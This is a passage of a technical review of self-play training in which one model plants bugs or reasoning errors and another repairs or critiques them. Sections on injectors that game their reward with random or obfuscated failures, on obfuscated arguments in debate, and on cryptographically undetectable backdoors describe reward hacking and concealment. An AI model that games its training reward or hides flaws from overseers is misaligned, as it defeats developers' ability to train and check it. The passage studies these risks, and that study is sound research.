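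Next, Self-play SWE-RL removed the solve rate from the injector's reward, leaving +1 for any bug that passed the validity check and −1 for any that failed. The full reward performed only slightly better, a difference the paper calls largely negligible. It suggests that the solve rate is too weak and noisy a signal, because a single number gives the injector little information about what made a bug hard. It adds that bugs of the wrong difficulty waste some of the repairer's training but do no harm.

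For a bug at the ideal solve rate of 0.26, the reward from eight attempts has a standard deviation of about 0.44, which is larger than the 0.28 drop in expected reward when the solve rate rises to 0.5. About one ideal bug in eleven also earns −0.8 because all eight attempts happen to fail. An injector can average out this noise over many bugs, but it had only 150 training steps to do so.

The test could have missed a true advantage of one or two points for the solve-rate reward. The comparison averages results over all 1,231 problems in the two benchmarks. If the 2-point error shrinks with the square root of the number of problems, it becomes about 1.3 points, not counting any variation between training runs.

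The simpler reward left other controls on difficulty in place. The prompt asked for complex bugs, and the validity check rejected those that changed too few files or broke too few tests. If the system still turned failed repairs into new bugs, it also kept adding material that the repairer had found difficult. Because both roles share the same weights, training the repairer still changed the injector. The experiment shows that using the solve rate in the reward added little to these controls, so difficulty may still matter.

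The prompt seems to have mattered more than the reward. The plain request for bugs, which produced the one-line changes, gave the worst results of the three prompts, though the model still improved. Asking the injector to remove large pieces of code worked better, and mixing that prompt with one that asked it to undo past code changes worked best. If the plain prompt was used with the full reward, the solve rate did not push the injector far beyond trivial bugs.

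Training only on stored bugs was also worse than full self-play. Wei and colleagues collected valid, solvable bugs from earlier runs, removed duplicates, and trained the model only to repair them. They conclude that the repairer needs a supply of bugs that changes as it learns. But this setup also removed the training on bug injection, which involves finding tests and working out what they cover. That practice could have helped the repairer, even though training on injection alone made the model worse. A cleaner test would keep the injection training and give the repairer only stored bugs.

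### Difficulty compared with other feedback

A later experiment also found only a modest benefit from basing the reward on the solve rate, s. *CompassPlay* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model to write and solve its own programming tasks, using the reward from *Absolute Zero*, which is 1 − s for tasks solved some of the time. It compared this with a version that gave the task writer no training of its own, and with another that rewarded tasks by how closely the weight changes from training on them would match those from 32 reference mathematics problems.

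| Reward for the task writer | Coding average (%) | Mathematics average (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Difficulty | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| Match with reference problems | 58.4 | 50.4 |

The difficulty reward added 1.9 points in coding and nothing in mathematics. The version without a reward had only one run, against three for each of the others, so even the coding gain is uncertain. The third reward did better because a model can learn different things from two equally hard tasks. It also had an advantage because its reference problems came from one of the subjects being tested. It needed more computation, but when each method used about 69 GPU-hours, it still led the difficulty reward by 1.0 points in coding and 0.7 in mathematics.

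More detailed feedback also helped in *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), where a model writes optimization problems. The model's reward measures whether a problem's structure is informative for the solver. This reward worked better than one based on the solve rate, and replacing it with a yes-or-no reward made results worse. These results fit Wei and colleagues' explanation that a single number gives too little information about what to change.

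Longer training may need more than a difficulty reward. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) trained models to invent and prove mathematical statements. Training ran for more than 6 billion tokens, compared with roughly 2.5 billion in each run of Self-play SWE-RL. The paper found that keeping training from collapsing required, among other things, a reward for the quality of the invented statements. A reward that makes little difference over 150 steps could still help or hurt over a much longer run.

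In Pu and colleagues' experiments, the validity check affected accuracy far more than the choice of reward did. With a strict check, accuracy rose from about 0.14 to between 0.67 and 0.71 under three combinations of rewards for the task writer and the solver. Without the check, all four combinations ended below 0.01. Every version rewarded the task writer for difficulty, so these runs cannot show what would happen without that incentive.

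### Choosing a target for a critic

The first priority in training a critic is therefore a reliable validity check and a varied supply of errors. But the finding that solve-rate feedback hardly matters may not apply to critics, because Chen, Juneja, Yang and their colleagues all train the injector and the critic as separate models. With separate models, an injector rewarded only for valid errors would learn nothing about the critic, whereas the injector in Self-play SWE-RL changed whenever the repairer did.

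Feedback may also be less noisy for a critic. A repair attempt can involve a long session of reading code and running tests, while a verdict on one step of reasoning takes much less compute, so developers can run more attempts per error. But under Wei and colleagues' rule, 32 attempts would lower the target success rate to 11%. A tent-shaped reward, or the reward s(1 − s), would keep it at 50%.

A low target also favors correct steps that the validity check mistakes for errors, as it did in Yang and colleagues' system. If the critic wrongly flags such a step 10% of the time, the rule in Self-play SWE-RL gives it an expected reward of about 0.05 with eight attempts, compared with −0.62 for a real error that the critic catches 90% of the time. A tent-shaped reward gives both about 0.2. If the false-alarm rate were 26%, correct steps would receive the highest expected reward possible under the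 low-target rule.

A 50% target can reward the injector even when the critic is guessing, because random guessing also flags half of all planted errors. Besides asking the critic to locate the error, developers could compare how often it flags the altered step and the original, and reward the injector only if the critic flags the altered step more often. A guessing critic would flag both about equally often, and so would many critics when the altered step is correct. The comparison would take more attempts and would withhold the reward for real errors that the critic cannot yet detect.

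## Telling a hard error from one that no critic can catch

When a critic misses an error on every attempt, the training record doesn't show whether it could learn to catch that error with more training or could never catch it. Rewarding the injector for an intermediate success rate by its opponent favors errors that the opponent can catch. But in an appendix to their paper on Self-play SWE-RL, Wei and colleagues argue that a sufficiently capable injector could earn its full reward under such a rule while its opponent learned nothing useful.

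### An injector that sets its own failure rate

Chess and Go are zero-sum games, and long self-play has produced superhuman players in both. The injector's goal in Self-play SWE-RL is instead a particular solve rate, which it can reach without posing a problem that anyone could learn to solve.

An injector that writes the tests can use the most direct method, which is to write a test that ignores the code and passes at random 26% of the time. Requiring tests to give the same result every time does not help much, because a test can compute a random-looking but repeatable result from the text of the submitted repair. If the injector cannot change the tests, it can put the random failure into the program, then make the whole program so hard to read that the repairer cannot find the change.

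Under the reward in Self-play SWE-RL, a bug of this kind has an expected reward of about 0.37, the highest possible, however good the repairer becomes. About 91% of groups of eight attempts would contain both successes and failures, so most groups would produce a training update. But the successful attempts differ from the failed ones only by luck, so the updates that favor them cancel out on average.

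Wei and colleagues present this as theory, not observation. They add that even a superintelligent injector might never devise such a strategy if it were unaware of its own situation.

A critic's verdict doesn't depend on running a test, so the injector can't make the scoring random. It can get a similar result by planting errors the critic has no evidence to detect, such as changed dates in summaries of documents the critic never sees. The critic can then only guess. If the target is a 50% catch rate, guessing earns the injector its full reward unless developers also compare these verdicts with the critic's verdicts on the unaltered summaries.

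### One source of difficulty, used forever

A less powerful injector could stall the game in a more ordinary way, which Wei and colleagues call "tunnel-vision", by finding one feature that controls difficulty and repeatedly adjusting it. If its opponent struggles with long multiplication, the injector adds digits until the success rate is right, then adds more as the opponent improves. In software, it can hide the same type of bug in increasingly confusing code.

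Joining tasks has the same effect. A repairer that fixes each of five bugs 77% of the time will fix all five only 27% of the time, if its successes are independent. When the repairer reaches 88% per bug, the injector can join ten bugs and bring the rate of fixing all of them back down to 28%. The repairer does learn something, unlike in the coin-toss case, but only about a narrow set of problems, and eventually it stops improving even on those.

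A reward for an intermediate success rate can't rule out either strategy, because it depends only on how often the critic succeeds, not on why its other attempts failed or what it could learn from them. An error in a long multiplication and a misused theorem earn the injector the same reward if the critic catches each half of the time. Raising the target rate from 25% to 50% only changes how many digits the injector adds to the multiplication.

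Wei and colleagues propose two main remedies. The first is to base the tasks on real material, such as a large and varied collection of code repositories or documents, because the injector has no incentive to seek variety itself. The second is to limit self-play. The injector can learn to pass the validity check and to judge difficulty roughly, but it should stay close to its initial instructions and stop short of its best strategy. Where language skills matter, Wei and colleagues would also keep training on current human text, since two models that communicate only with each other may drift away from ordinary language.

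Limiting self-play gives up part of the original hope, because an injector that must not become too good at injecting errors cannot provide an endless curriculum. Wei and colleagues offer no test for when to stop. Developers could at least count how many errors of each kind earn rewards in each round, and stop when one kind begins to crowd out the rest.

### Trying the same bugs on a stronger model

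In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) approached the problem by giving the unsolved bugs to a second model. Their injector planted bugs in real software projects written in Go, Python, TypeScript and JavaScript. The repairer, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, made four attempts at each bug. Of the 63 groups of attempts, 3 had only successes, 13 had mixed results and 47 had only failures. The 50 groups without mixed results, or 79%, were silent.

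A stronger model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, then tried the 47 unsolved bugs. Liang and colleagues call it the teacher and keep it frozen throughout. It fixed 17 of the bugs at least once in four attempts, and 9 at least twice. Those 17 were therefore hard for the repairer but solvable by a model of similar size.

The other 30 remain undecided. A teacher with a 20% chance of fixing a bug still fails four times in a row 41% of the time, and a better model might fix bugs that this one never could. All 30 are fixable in principle, since restoring the original code would repair any of them.

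Giving the repairer more attempts resolves few of these cases. In a separate comparison, Liang and colleagues kept the models and bugs fixed and raised the number of attempts from four to eight. The share of bugs that the repairer never fixed fell only from 34.9% to 32.1%, so the four extra attempts fixed about one in twelve of the apparently impossible bugs. Trying a stronger model was far more informative, since the teacher fixed about two thirds of them in at least half of its four attempts.

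Training on the teacher's repairs also seemed to help the repairer fix some bugs that it had never fixed before. After 12 training steps, it fixed three of five such bugs in some attempts but not all, so those three could now provide a signal for reinforcement learning. Five bugs are too few for a firm estimate. But at the one-in-twelve rate, extra attempts alone would seldom have produced three, although bugs that the teacher can fix may be easier than average.

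### Rewarding the injector for a gap

SWE-Growth, which Liang and colleagues built on these findings, rewards the injector for a valid bug only if the repairer can learn from it. The repairer can learn by imitating the teacher's successful repairs or by comparing its own successes and failures through group-relative training. The table shows the rule for four attempts by each model.

| Repairer's successes | Teacher's successes | Use in training | Injector's reward |
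|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | None | 0 |
| 0 | 2 or more | Imitation | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | More than the repairer | Reinforcement learning | 1 |
| 1 to 3 | No more than the repairer | None | 0 |
| 4 | Not needed | None | 0 |

After imitation, the system measures the repairer again before choosing bugs for reinforcement learning. The injector's penalty for an invalid bug is 1 if the software no longer runs or the damage is catastrophic, and 0.4 for most other faults. There is no penalty for an otherwise acceptable change that fails to break the target tests.

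This rule greatly reduces the reward for bugs that can only be fixed by guessing, because the repairer and the teacher guess correctly equally often. The teacher will sometimes do better by luck, but with four attempts each and the repairer measured only once, such a bug would be rewarded at most about 36% of the time. A bug that the repairer fixes 30% of the time and the teacher 90% would be rewarded about 95% of the time. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that these small samples are noisy and that a single attempt can decide whether a bug qualifies.

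Rewarding the gap between the teacher and the repairer also helps keep the injector from fixating on one kind of problem. Adding digits to a multiplication earns a reward only while the teacher is better than the repairer at long multiplication. Once the repairer catches up, longer multiplications no longer earn a reliable reward, and the injector has to find another weakness in the repairer. A reward based only on the repairer's solve rate never forces that change.

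### Three rounds with and without a teacher

Liang and colleagues compared SWE-Growth with their own version of Self-play SWE-RL and with a version that added the teacher's repairs but kept the original injector reward. The table gives the share of issues solved on SWE-Bench Pro, where the repairer started at 27.7%. Round 0 follows a short warm-up in which the repairer imitated another model, Kimi K3.

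| Issues solved (%) | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without a teacher | 28.2 ± 1.1 | 28.6 ± 1.3 | 29.1 ± 1.3 |
| Self-play with the teacher's repairs | 28.4 ± 1.4 | 29.2 ± 1.1 | 29.9 ± 1.4 |
| SWE-Growth | 28.5 ± 1.3 | 30.2 ± 1.1 | 31.7 ± 1.1 |

From round 0 to round 2, SWE-Growth gained 3.2 points, while self-play without a teacher gained 0.9. The figures after ± are standard deviations over three evaluations. They imply a standard error of about 1 point for the final difference of 2.6 points, so luck in the evaluations is unlikely to explain it. SWE-Growth also scored 17.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks not used in training, compared with 13.1% for self-play without a teacher.

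The standard deviations do not measure variation between training runs. In round 1, the repairer's weights changed only 14 times, five times through imitation and nine through reinforcement learning. A 1.7-point gain from so little training is surprising, and repeating the whole run would test it better than evaluating the same model again.

Adding the teacher's repairs to ordinary self-play accounts for less than a third of the final difference. The remaining 1.8 points could come from choosing better bugs for the repairer, from the injector's new reward, or from both. The choice of bugs seems to matter somewhat. In round 2, the repairer reached 31.0% when it practised on every bug with mixed results, and 30.5% when it practised on a random selection as large as the one SWE-Growth used. Liang and colleagues report no run that changes only the injector's reward, so its share of the gain is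 unknown.

They do report how training changed the injector. The repairer fixed 24.0% of the trained injector's bugs on every attempt, compared with 8.7% of a frozen injector's. The teacher fixed 60.0% and 39.1% on every attempt. So training made the bugs easier rather than pushing them toward unbeatable. The extra bugs that the repairer always fixed were of no use to it. But among bugs with mixed results, the teacher did better than the repairer on all nine of the trained injector's, compared with six of the frozen injector's ten.

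The curriculum still stopped producing gains, and Liang and colleagues ended training when scores on a separate development set leveled off. The best SWE-Bench Pro score was 32.0% with 101 source issues and 33.3% with 1,000. The larger collection did not help on Terminal-Bench, where the corresponding scores were 17.5% and 16.1%.

### The strongest critic has no stronger teacher

The gap between teacher and repairer is a practical version of regret, the difference between the best achievable result on a task and the learner's own result. Regret-based environment design chooses training tasks by this difference. An early example, PAIRED (2020), generates tasks from the relative performance of two agents, according to Liang and colleagues. A task that nobody can do has no regret, because the best achievable result is also a failure.

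Regret can mislead when the learner cannot close the gap, and Liang and colleagues cite later work in which such tasks made learning stall. A critic would face this problem if its teacher could read the source document but the critic could not. The teacher would catch every changed date, the critic would keep guessing, and the injector would collect rewards indefinitely. The teacher therefore needs the same inputs and tools as the critic.

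Developers who measure a gap between two critics would also have to count false alarms. Otherwise, a teacher that flags nearly everything would seem to catch errors that the critic misses.

The strongest available critic has no stronger model to teach it. SWE-Growth suggests that a teacher can help without being stronger overall. In one experiment, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which solved 192 of 688 SWE-Bench Pro issues, compared with 195 for the untrained repairer. After one round with this teacher, the repairer solved 208. The gain is modest and comes from a single run, but it makes sense if the teacher could fix some bugs that the repairer could not.

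A teacher that was stronger overall did not produce a better repairer either. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solves 51.2% of SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 38.5% for the default teacher, but the repairer that learned from it reached 31.1%, compared with 31.7% with the default. That 0.6-point difference is small enough to be noise.

Developers of the strongest critic could therefore compare it with a different model of similar strength, or with a copy of itself that has more time to think. Liang and colleagues did not test either approach on critics. If every available model missed an error, developers still wouldn't know whether a better critic could catch it. In theory, some errors are too hard for any practical critic to find.

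### Flaws that nobody can locate

That theory comes partly from debate, a proposed way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models defend opposing answers and break their arguments into smaller claims until a human judge can settle one. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes a weakness found in tests of debate with human debaters and judges.

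An obfuscated argument is long, reaches a false conclusion and contains only a few flawed steps. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can only object that each step has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can raise the same objection to a long, sound argument, so the judge cannot easily tell the two cases apart.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of large primes. A quick test can prove that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger than X. At least one of these claims must be false, but anyone who could identify a false claim for every choice of X could find the factors.

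They don't expect this example to defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn that factoring is hard and that a failure to find a factor proves little. They were more worried by their physics debates, where they could construct obfuscated arguments for every question they had been studying. The dishonest debater repeatedly picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. After enough repetitions, the debater has several false claims to build on but doesn't know which ones are false.

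Planted errors come with a label even when nobody could find them unaided, and an injector can plant errors that it could not find itself. For example, it can easily change one line in a derivation of 1,000 steps, but a critic that can check only ten steps, with no clue about where to look, will find the change 1% of the time.

The RSA example also shows that detecting an error can be far easier than locating it. Suppose the false argument divides the possible factors into thousands of ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. A critic that can run the primality test will reject the argument every time, but it will almost never name a range that contains a factor. If developers score only the locations it gives, the error will seem impossible to catch, so they have good reason to also score whether the critic rejects the argument.

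### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, breaks its claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim for closer examination and labels the estimator's probability too high or too low. The prover is rewarded only if it gets the direction right, and the reward depends on the size of the estimator's mistake.

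If one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify which, the estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true and still reject the conclusion, because it predicts that one of them is false. The prover will probably pick a true subclaim, for which 90% is only 10 points too low. If the prover hides the flaw in the same way one level further down, the estimator's error shrinks to about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little by hiding the flaw from both models.

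Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, for any prover, some estimator can keep the average reward for false answers low while using computation comparable to the prover's. That computation still grows quickly with q, the number of subclaims at each level. Its bound includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof shows only that the estimator exists. Nobody can run the procedure that constructs it, because it needs the true answers at every step, so training would have to find an equivalent estimator some other way. A July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

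An honest prover has its own guarantee only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, flaws in a few of them won't reverse the majority. A chain of 20 steps that must all hold is much less stable. If each step has a 5% chance of error, the errors could be spread so that every case has one wrong step, which would make the conclusion always false. The method can reject such an argument even when it is correct.

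A critic could borrow the idea by stating how likely each step is to be wrong, instead of naming a single step. Developers know where the planted error is, so they could score these probabilities directly and give the critic some credit for narrowing the search. The guarantees carry over less well, because many mathematical solutions and programs, the usual targets of error injectors, are chains in which one wrong step ruins the result. A critic that rejected every chain it could not fully verify would raise many false alarms. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and reserving their own method for claims that rest on less exact evidence.

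### Detectable in principle, but not in practice

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game that is closer to planting bugs. An attacker starts with a function that answers yes or no to every input. One input, called the trigger, is then chosen at random. The attacker must produce an altered function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs. A defender receives either the original function and a random input, or the altered function and the trigger, and must say which pair it received.

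With unlimited computation, the defender's chance of error is roughly proportional to dε, so the defender is almost always right when ε is much smaller than 1/d. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs on which functions from the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender predicts the function's answer on the suspicious input from a small random sample of its other answers, repeats this with new samples and takes a majority vote. Because the samples rarely include altered answers, the vote usually matches the original function, so the defender can detect an altered answer by comparing it with the vote.

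With limited computation, the result depends on the type of function. The same method works efficiently whenever an efficient algorithm can learn that type of function from examples. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender doesn't need to learn anything. A change that affects very few inputs involves an unusually deep branch, so the defender can just check how deep the suspicious input goes in the tree.

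If two cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient defender can do meaningfully better than chance on circuits of moderate size, which can represent ordinary programs. In the proof, the attacker changes the program's output on one of its 2ⁿ inputs and scrambles the program to hide the change. A defender with unlimited computation would almost always detect this error.

One assumption is that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The other concerns indistinguishability obfuscation, a way to scramble programs efficiently so that no efficient method can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that behave identically. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, but said the weaknesses do not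 affect the US post-quantum standards. Those standards could not be secure without one-way functions, so the announcement gives no new reason to doubt the first assumption. The weaknesses could still affect the assumptions behind known methods of obfuscation, or the difficulty of factoring, on which the RSA example depends. The theorem on unlimited computation and the one on prover-estimator debate need no such assumptions.

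If obfuscation were impossible, the argument that some changes defeat every efficient defender would lose its support, but an efficient critic might still be unable to find every planted bug.

The defender's task in the game is also easier than a critic's in some ways and harder in others. The defender is given the input on which the program goes wrong, whereas a critic reading code usually has to find one. But a critic usually knows what the program is supposed to do, while the defender has to infer this from a function that may already contain the change. The trigger in the game is random, whereas an injector chooses where to plant its errors. Christiano and colleagues explain that an attacker who can choose the trigger could easily make a change undetectable. Knowing what the program should do may protect a critic from this, but their theorems do not cover that case.

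The theorem on circuits also describes the worst case. It shows that undetectable changes exist under its assumptions, but it doesn't show that an injector rewarded for missed errors would find them. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their construction, though they consider less formal kinds of obfuscation much more plausible.

They also note that a defender who had the secret key used to build the program could easily detect the trigger. Developers have a similar advantage over the injector, because they keep the original work and can see everything that changed. Limiting the size of each change also leaves the injector little room to scramble the surrounding work. A critic trained only on small, readable changes will have less practice at detecting deliberate concealment, which matters mainly if its job includes catching sabotage.

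## Anchored Self-Play: errors that grow harder but less realistic

Planted errors that a model can learn to catch are still poor practice if they look nothing like the errors in ordinary work. Choi and colleagues measured this problem by testing one repairer on bugs from several sources throughout its training. Their remedy, anchored self-play, uses a small pool of reference bugs to keep training close to the errors that matter.

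### One model that plants and repairs bugs

A single model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, acts as both injector and repairer, so every update changes both. It trains on 900 short Python problems from BigCodeBench. As injector, the model receives a problem with a correct solution and is prompted to add one or a few subtle bugs without changing the overall structure. It can edit the code in any way, as long as the program still runs and fails a unit test. As repairer, it reads the damaged program and the test output, then writes a complete corrected program.

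The injector writes four bugs for each task, and the repairer makes four attempts at each valid one. A valid bug earns the injector +1 if its solve rate is between 0.25 and 0.75, and −0.2 if the rate is 0 or 1. An invalid bug earns −1. Four attempts can't produce a rate between 0 and 0.25 or between 0.75 and 1, so the band covers every mixed result. The full reward therefore goes to exactly those bugs that give the repairer a training signal. For a bug with a true solve rate of p, the expected reward is

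1 − 1.2[p⁴ + (1 − p)⁴],

which peaks at 0.85 when p is 50% and is still 0.62 when p is 25%.

An edit that no programmer would make therefore receives as much reward as a common mistake, provided the repairer sometimes fixes it.

### The same tasks with bugs from four sources

Choi and colleagues built BugSourceBench to measure the effect of realism. Its main test set has 127 tasks, each with four faulty programs from different sources. The four programs share the same task and unit tests, so differences in the solve rate come from the bugs.

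| Source | How the faulty program arose | Solve rate before training |
|---|---|---|
| People | Annotators made one to four small edits to a correct solution | 58.3% |
| People editing model code | Annotators changed a faulty draft by GPT-5-mini and kept it faulty | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | The model tried to solve the task and failed | 7.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | The model tried to solve the task and failed | 7.0% |

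One task asks for the sum of each row in a table and then a statistical analysis of those sums. The annotator changed a setting in the analysis, while both models summed the columns instead of the rows. Undoing a small edit fixes a bug like the annotator's, but a bug like the models' reflects a misunderstanding that the repairer may share. This is especially likely for the Qwen errors, because the same model made them and has to repair them.

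In the first source, which the paper describes as human-written bugs, annotators planted the errors on request. They were told to imitate realistic slips, such as an off-by-one error, so these bugs are probably closer to ordinary human mistakes than an unguided injector's are. Only the two sets of model errors are strictly natural.

### Harder bugs and worse repairs

In tests against frozen opponents, both the injector and the repairer appeared to improve with training. A fixed repairer solved fewer of the injector's bugs over time, and the repairer in training solved more of a fixed injector's bugs. On BugSourceBench, however, the solve rate rose early and later fell, most strongly for the two sources that involved people.

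An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose there are only two kinds of bug, ordinary mistakes and odd edits. Early in training, 80% of the injector's bugs are ordinary mistakes, but later 80% are odd edits.

| Solve rate | Ordinary mistakes | Odd edits | Early injector's bugs | Late injector's bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early repairer | 60% | 20% | 52% | 28% |
| Late repairer | 50% | 60% | 52% | 58% |

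The bugs become harder as the injector changes, and the early repairer's solve rate falls from 52% to 28%. The repairer then improves from 28% to 58% against the late injector, but it becomes worse at fixing ordinary mistakes. Neither comparison shows this decline because neither measures ordinary mistakes separately. Changing the mixture of bugs was enough to make them harder overall, without making any ordinary mistake subtler.

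Something similar can happen when a model writes questions instead of bugs. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) examined questions from R-Zero, in which one model writes mathematics problems for another. Over the first 50 training steps, a measure of variety in wording fell from 35 to below 20. The questions then became much longer, and Yu and colleagues attribute most of their growing difficulty to length rather than deeper reasoning.

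The size of the drift in code repair is harder to establish. Choi and colleagues chose which stored version of each repairer to report by testing on 81 further tasks, with bugs from the same four sources. This selection favors versions from before the decline. A comparison in their appendix gives much lower scores for self-play on people's bugs:

| Solve rate (%) | People | People editing model code | Qwen errors | gpt-oss errors | Average |
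|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 58.3 | 30.8 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 25.8 |
| Self-play, main results | 63.7 | 31.5 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 29.1 |
| Self-play, appendix | 31.7 | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.0 | 20.9 |
| Anchored self-play, main results | 65.0 | 37.0 | 21.3 | 21.3 | 36.1 |

The paper does not explain why the two self-play rows differ. One row could come from a later version of the repairer, because its scores are lower on people's bugs and higher on model errors. If so, continued self-play halved the repairer's score on people's bugs, and the main results do not show most of that decline.

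Sharing weights between the two roles does not seem to cause the decline. In one comparison, self-play averaged 19.6% with separate weights and 20.9% with shared weights. Ten passes over the same 900 tasks could have caused overfitting, but anchored self-play used the same tasks and its scores held up much better. Drift is therefore the most likely explanation, although the evidence is indirect, because Choi and colleagues did not ask programmers to judge the bugs the injector produced late in training and print no examples of unrealistic bugs from ordinary self-play.

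### Pulling the injector back toward reference bugs

Anchored self-play uses reference bugs to train the repairer directly and to influence what the injector plants.

1. Developers collect valid bugs for the training tasks. The main experiment used 900, divided equally among the four sources.
2. On some training tasks, a reference bug replaces the injector's bug. Only the repairer learns from it, because the injector did not write it. Updating the injector on these tasks as well lowered the average solve rate from 36.1% to 33.6%.
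3. For each bug that the injector does write, a program extracts the changes from the correct solution. An embedding model converts them into a vector, a list of numbers that places similar pieces of code close together. The resemblance score, s, is the average similarity to the five closest reference edits, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.
4. The system keeps a running average, B, of these scores. After each batch, the new value is 0.99 times the old one plus 0.01 times the batch's mean score.
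5. Each valid bug earns an extra 0.2(s − B), within fixed limits.

If the running average is 0.60, a bug with a resemblance score of 0.75 gains 0.03 in reward and one with a score of 0.40 loses 0.04. Difficulty matters much more, because a bug that the repairer sometimes fixes earns 1.2 more than one it always or never fixes. A realistic bug that is too easy or too hard therefore still earns a low reward.

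The small bonus can still have a large effect. When all four bugs for a task earn the basic +1, their rewards differ only in the resemblance bonus. Group-relative training divides by the standard deviation, which turns these slight differences into full-sized advantages. The running average has no effect in such a group unless a bonus reaches its limit, because the training method already subtracts the group's mean. The running average matters mainly in groups with an invalid bug, which receives no resemblance bonus.

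### What each part contributes

Choi and colleagues tested the two uses of the reference bugs separately and together:

| Training | Average solve rate |
|---|---|
| None | 25.8% |
| Self-play | 29.1% |
| Self-play with reference bugs mixed in | 29.5% |
| Self-play with the resemblance reward | 30.9% |
| Both (anchored self-play) | 36.1% |

The two parts added 0.4 and 1.8 points to self-play separately, but 7.0 together. Choi and colleagues suggest that they address different problems. The resemblance reward improves the bugs the injector writes, while mixing ensures that the repairer keeps seeing real reference bugs as the injector changes.

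With 508 test bugs, each average has a standard error of about 2 points, before counting variation between training runs, so the separate gains could be noise. The result for the full method is more reliable. It scored 36.4% with a different embedding model, 34.8% with separate weights for the two roles, and between 34.7% and 35.8% when the number of closest reference edits was 1, 10 or 20. When training started from DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B-Instruct instead, self-play reached 21.6% and anchored self-play 30.5%.

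About three quarters of the 7-point gain comes from better repair of model errors. On bugs written by people, the gain was only 1.3 points, or fewer than two bugs out of 127. The main results therefore show little benefit from anchoring on the bugs where drift hurt repair most, probably because the selected self-play version had not yet become worse at repairing them. Compared with the self-play score in the appendix, the gain on these bugs would be more than 30 points. Testing on realistic bugs and stopping early may prevent much of the decline, but it doesn't provide the extra skill at repairing model errors.

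Restricting the injector to a fixed set of edits worked less well. In that version, a program identified places where it could safely alter the code's structure, and the injector chose among them. The repairer averaged 23.4%, below its score before training.

Anchoring doesn't need a large pool. Fifty reference bugs, spread across the four sources, already improved the average, and larger pools helped further, mainly on model errors. The make-up of the pool also affected the results:

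| Reference pool | People | People editing model code | Qwen errors | gpt-oss errors | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 67.5% | 37.8% | 11.8% | 11.0% | 32.0% |
| Models only | 65.4% | 41.7% | 13.4% | 17.3% | 34.4% |
| All four sources | 65.0% | 37.0% | 21.3% | 21.3% | 36.1% |

The averages here are calculated from the four scores in each row. The paper swaps the first two averages, which makes the people-only pool look better than the models-only pool. On people's bugs, the three pools' scores are too close to separate with 127 tasks. The pools differ more clearly on model errors, where the mixed pool did best even though it also contained people's bugs.

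### From repairing bugs to detecting them

These experiments test repair on short functions, whereas a critic has to find errors among much larger amounts of correct work. Earlier research suggests that unrealistic training errors can harm a critic even more.

In *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022) studied detectors for simple bugs, such as using the wrong variable. One detector was almost perfect on planted bugs. When the test used real bugs from GitHub instead, its recall fell by 56 percentage points and its precision by 7. Adding correct code in a realistic proportion reduced its precision to 3%.

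He and colleagues then trained their detectors in a second phase on tens of thousands of correct functions mixed with either 626 real wrong-variable bugs or 872 real wrong-operator bugs. For comparison, they also ran the second phase with planted bugs instead of real ones.

| Second phase | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
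| None | 3.4% | 35.4% | 9.7% | 49.1% |
| Planted bugs | 35.6% | 6.3% | 26.9% | 5.9% |
| Real bugs | 64.8% | 13.7% | 52.3% | 44.0% |

The last two rows isolate the effect of real bugs, which roughly doubled precision and raised recall. But the wrong-variable detector still missed many more bugs than it had before the second phase. The order and proportion of real and planted bugs also mattered. When He and colleagues combined the real bugs with about 147,000 planted ones in a single phase, precision on wrong-variable bugs reached only 5.7%. A small reference pool can be enough, but not if planted errors far outnumber it.

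An injector that learns doesn't automatically avoid the problem. He and colleagues also trained detectors on bugs from BugLab, an earlier system whose injector learns alongside a detector. On the realistic test, these detectors had a precision of 1.2% for wrong variables and 3.1% for wrong operators.

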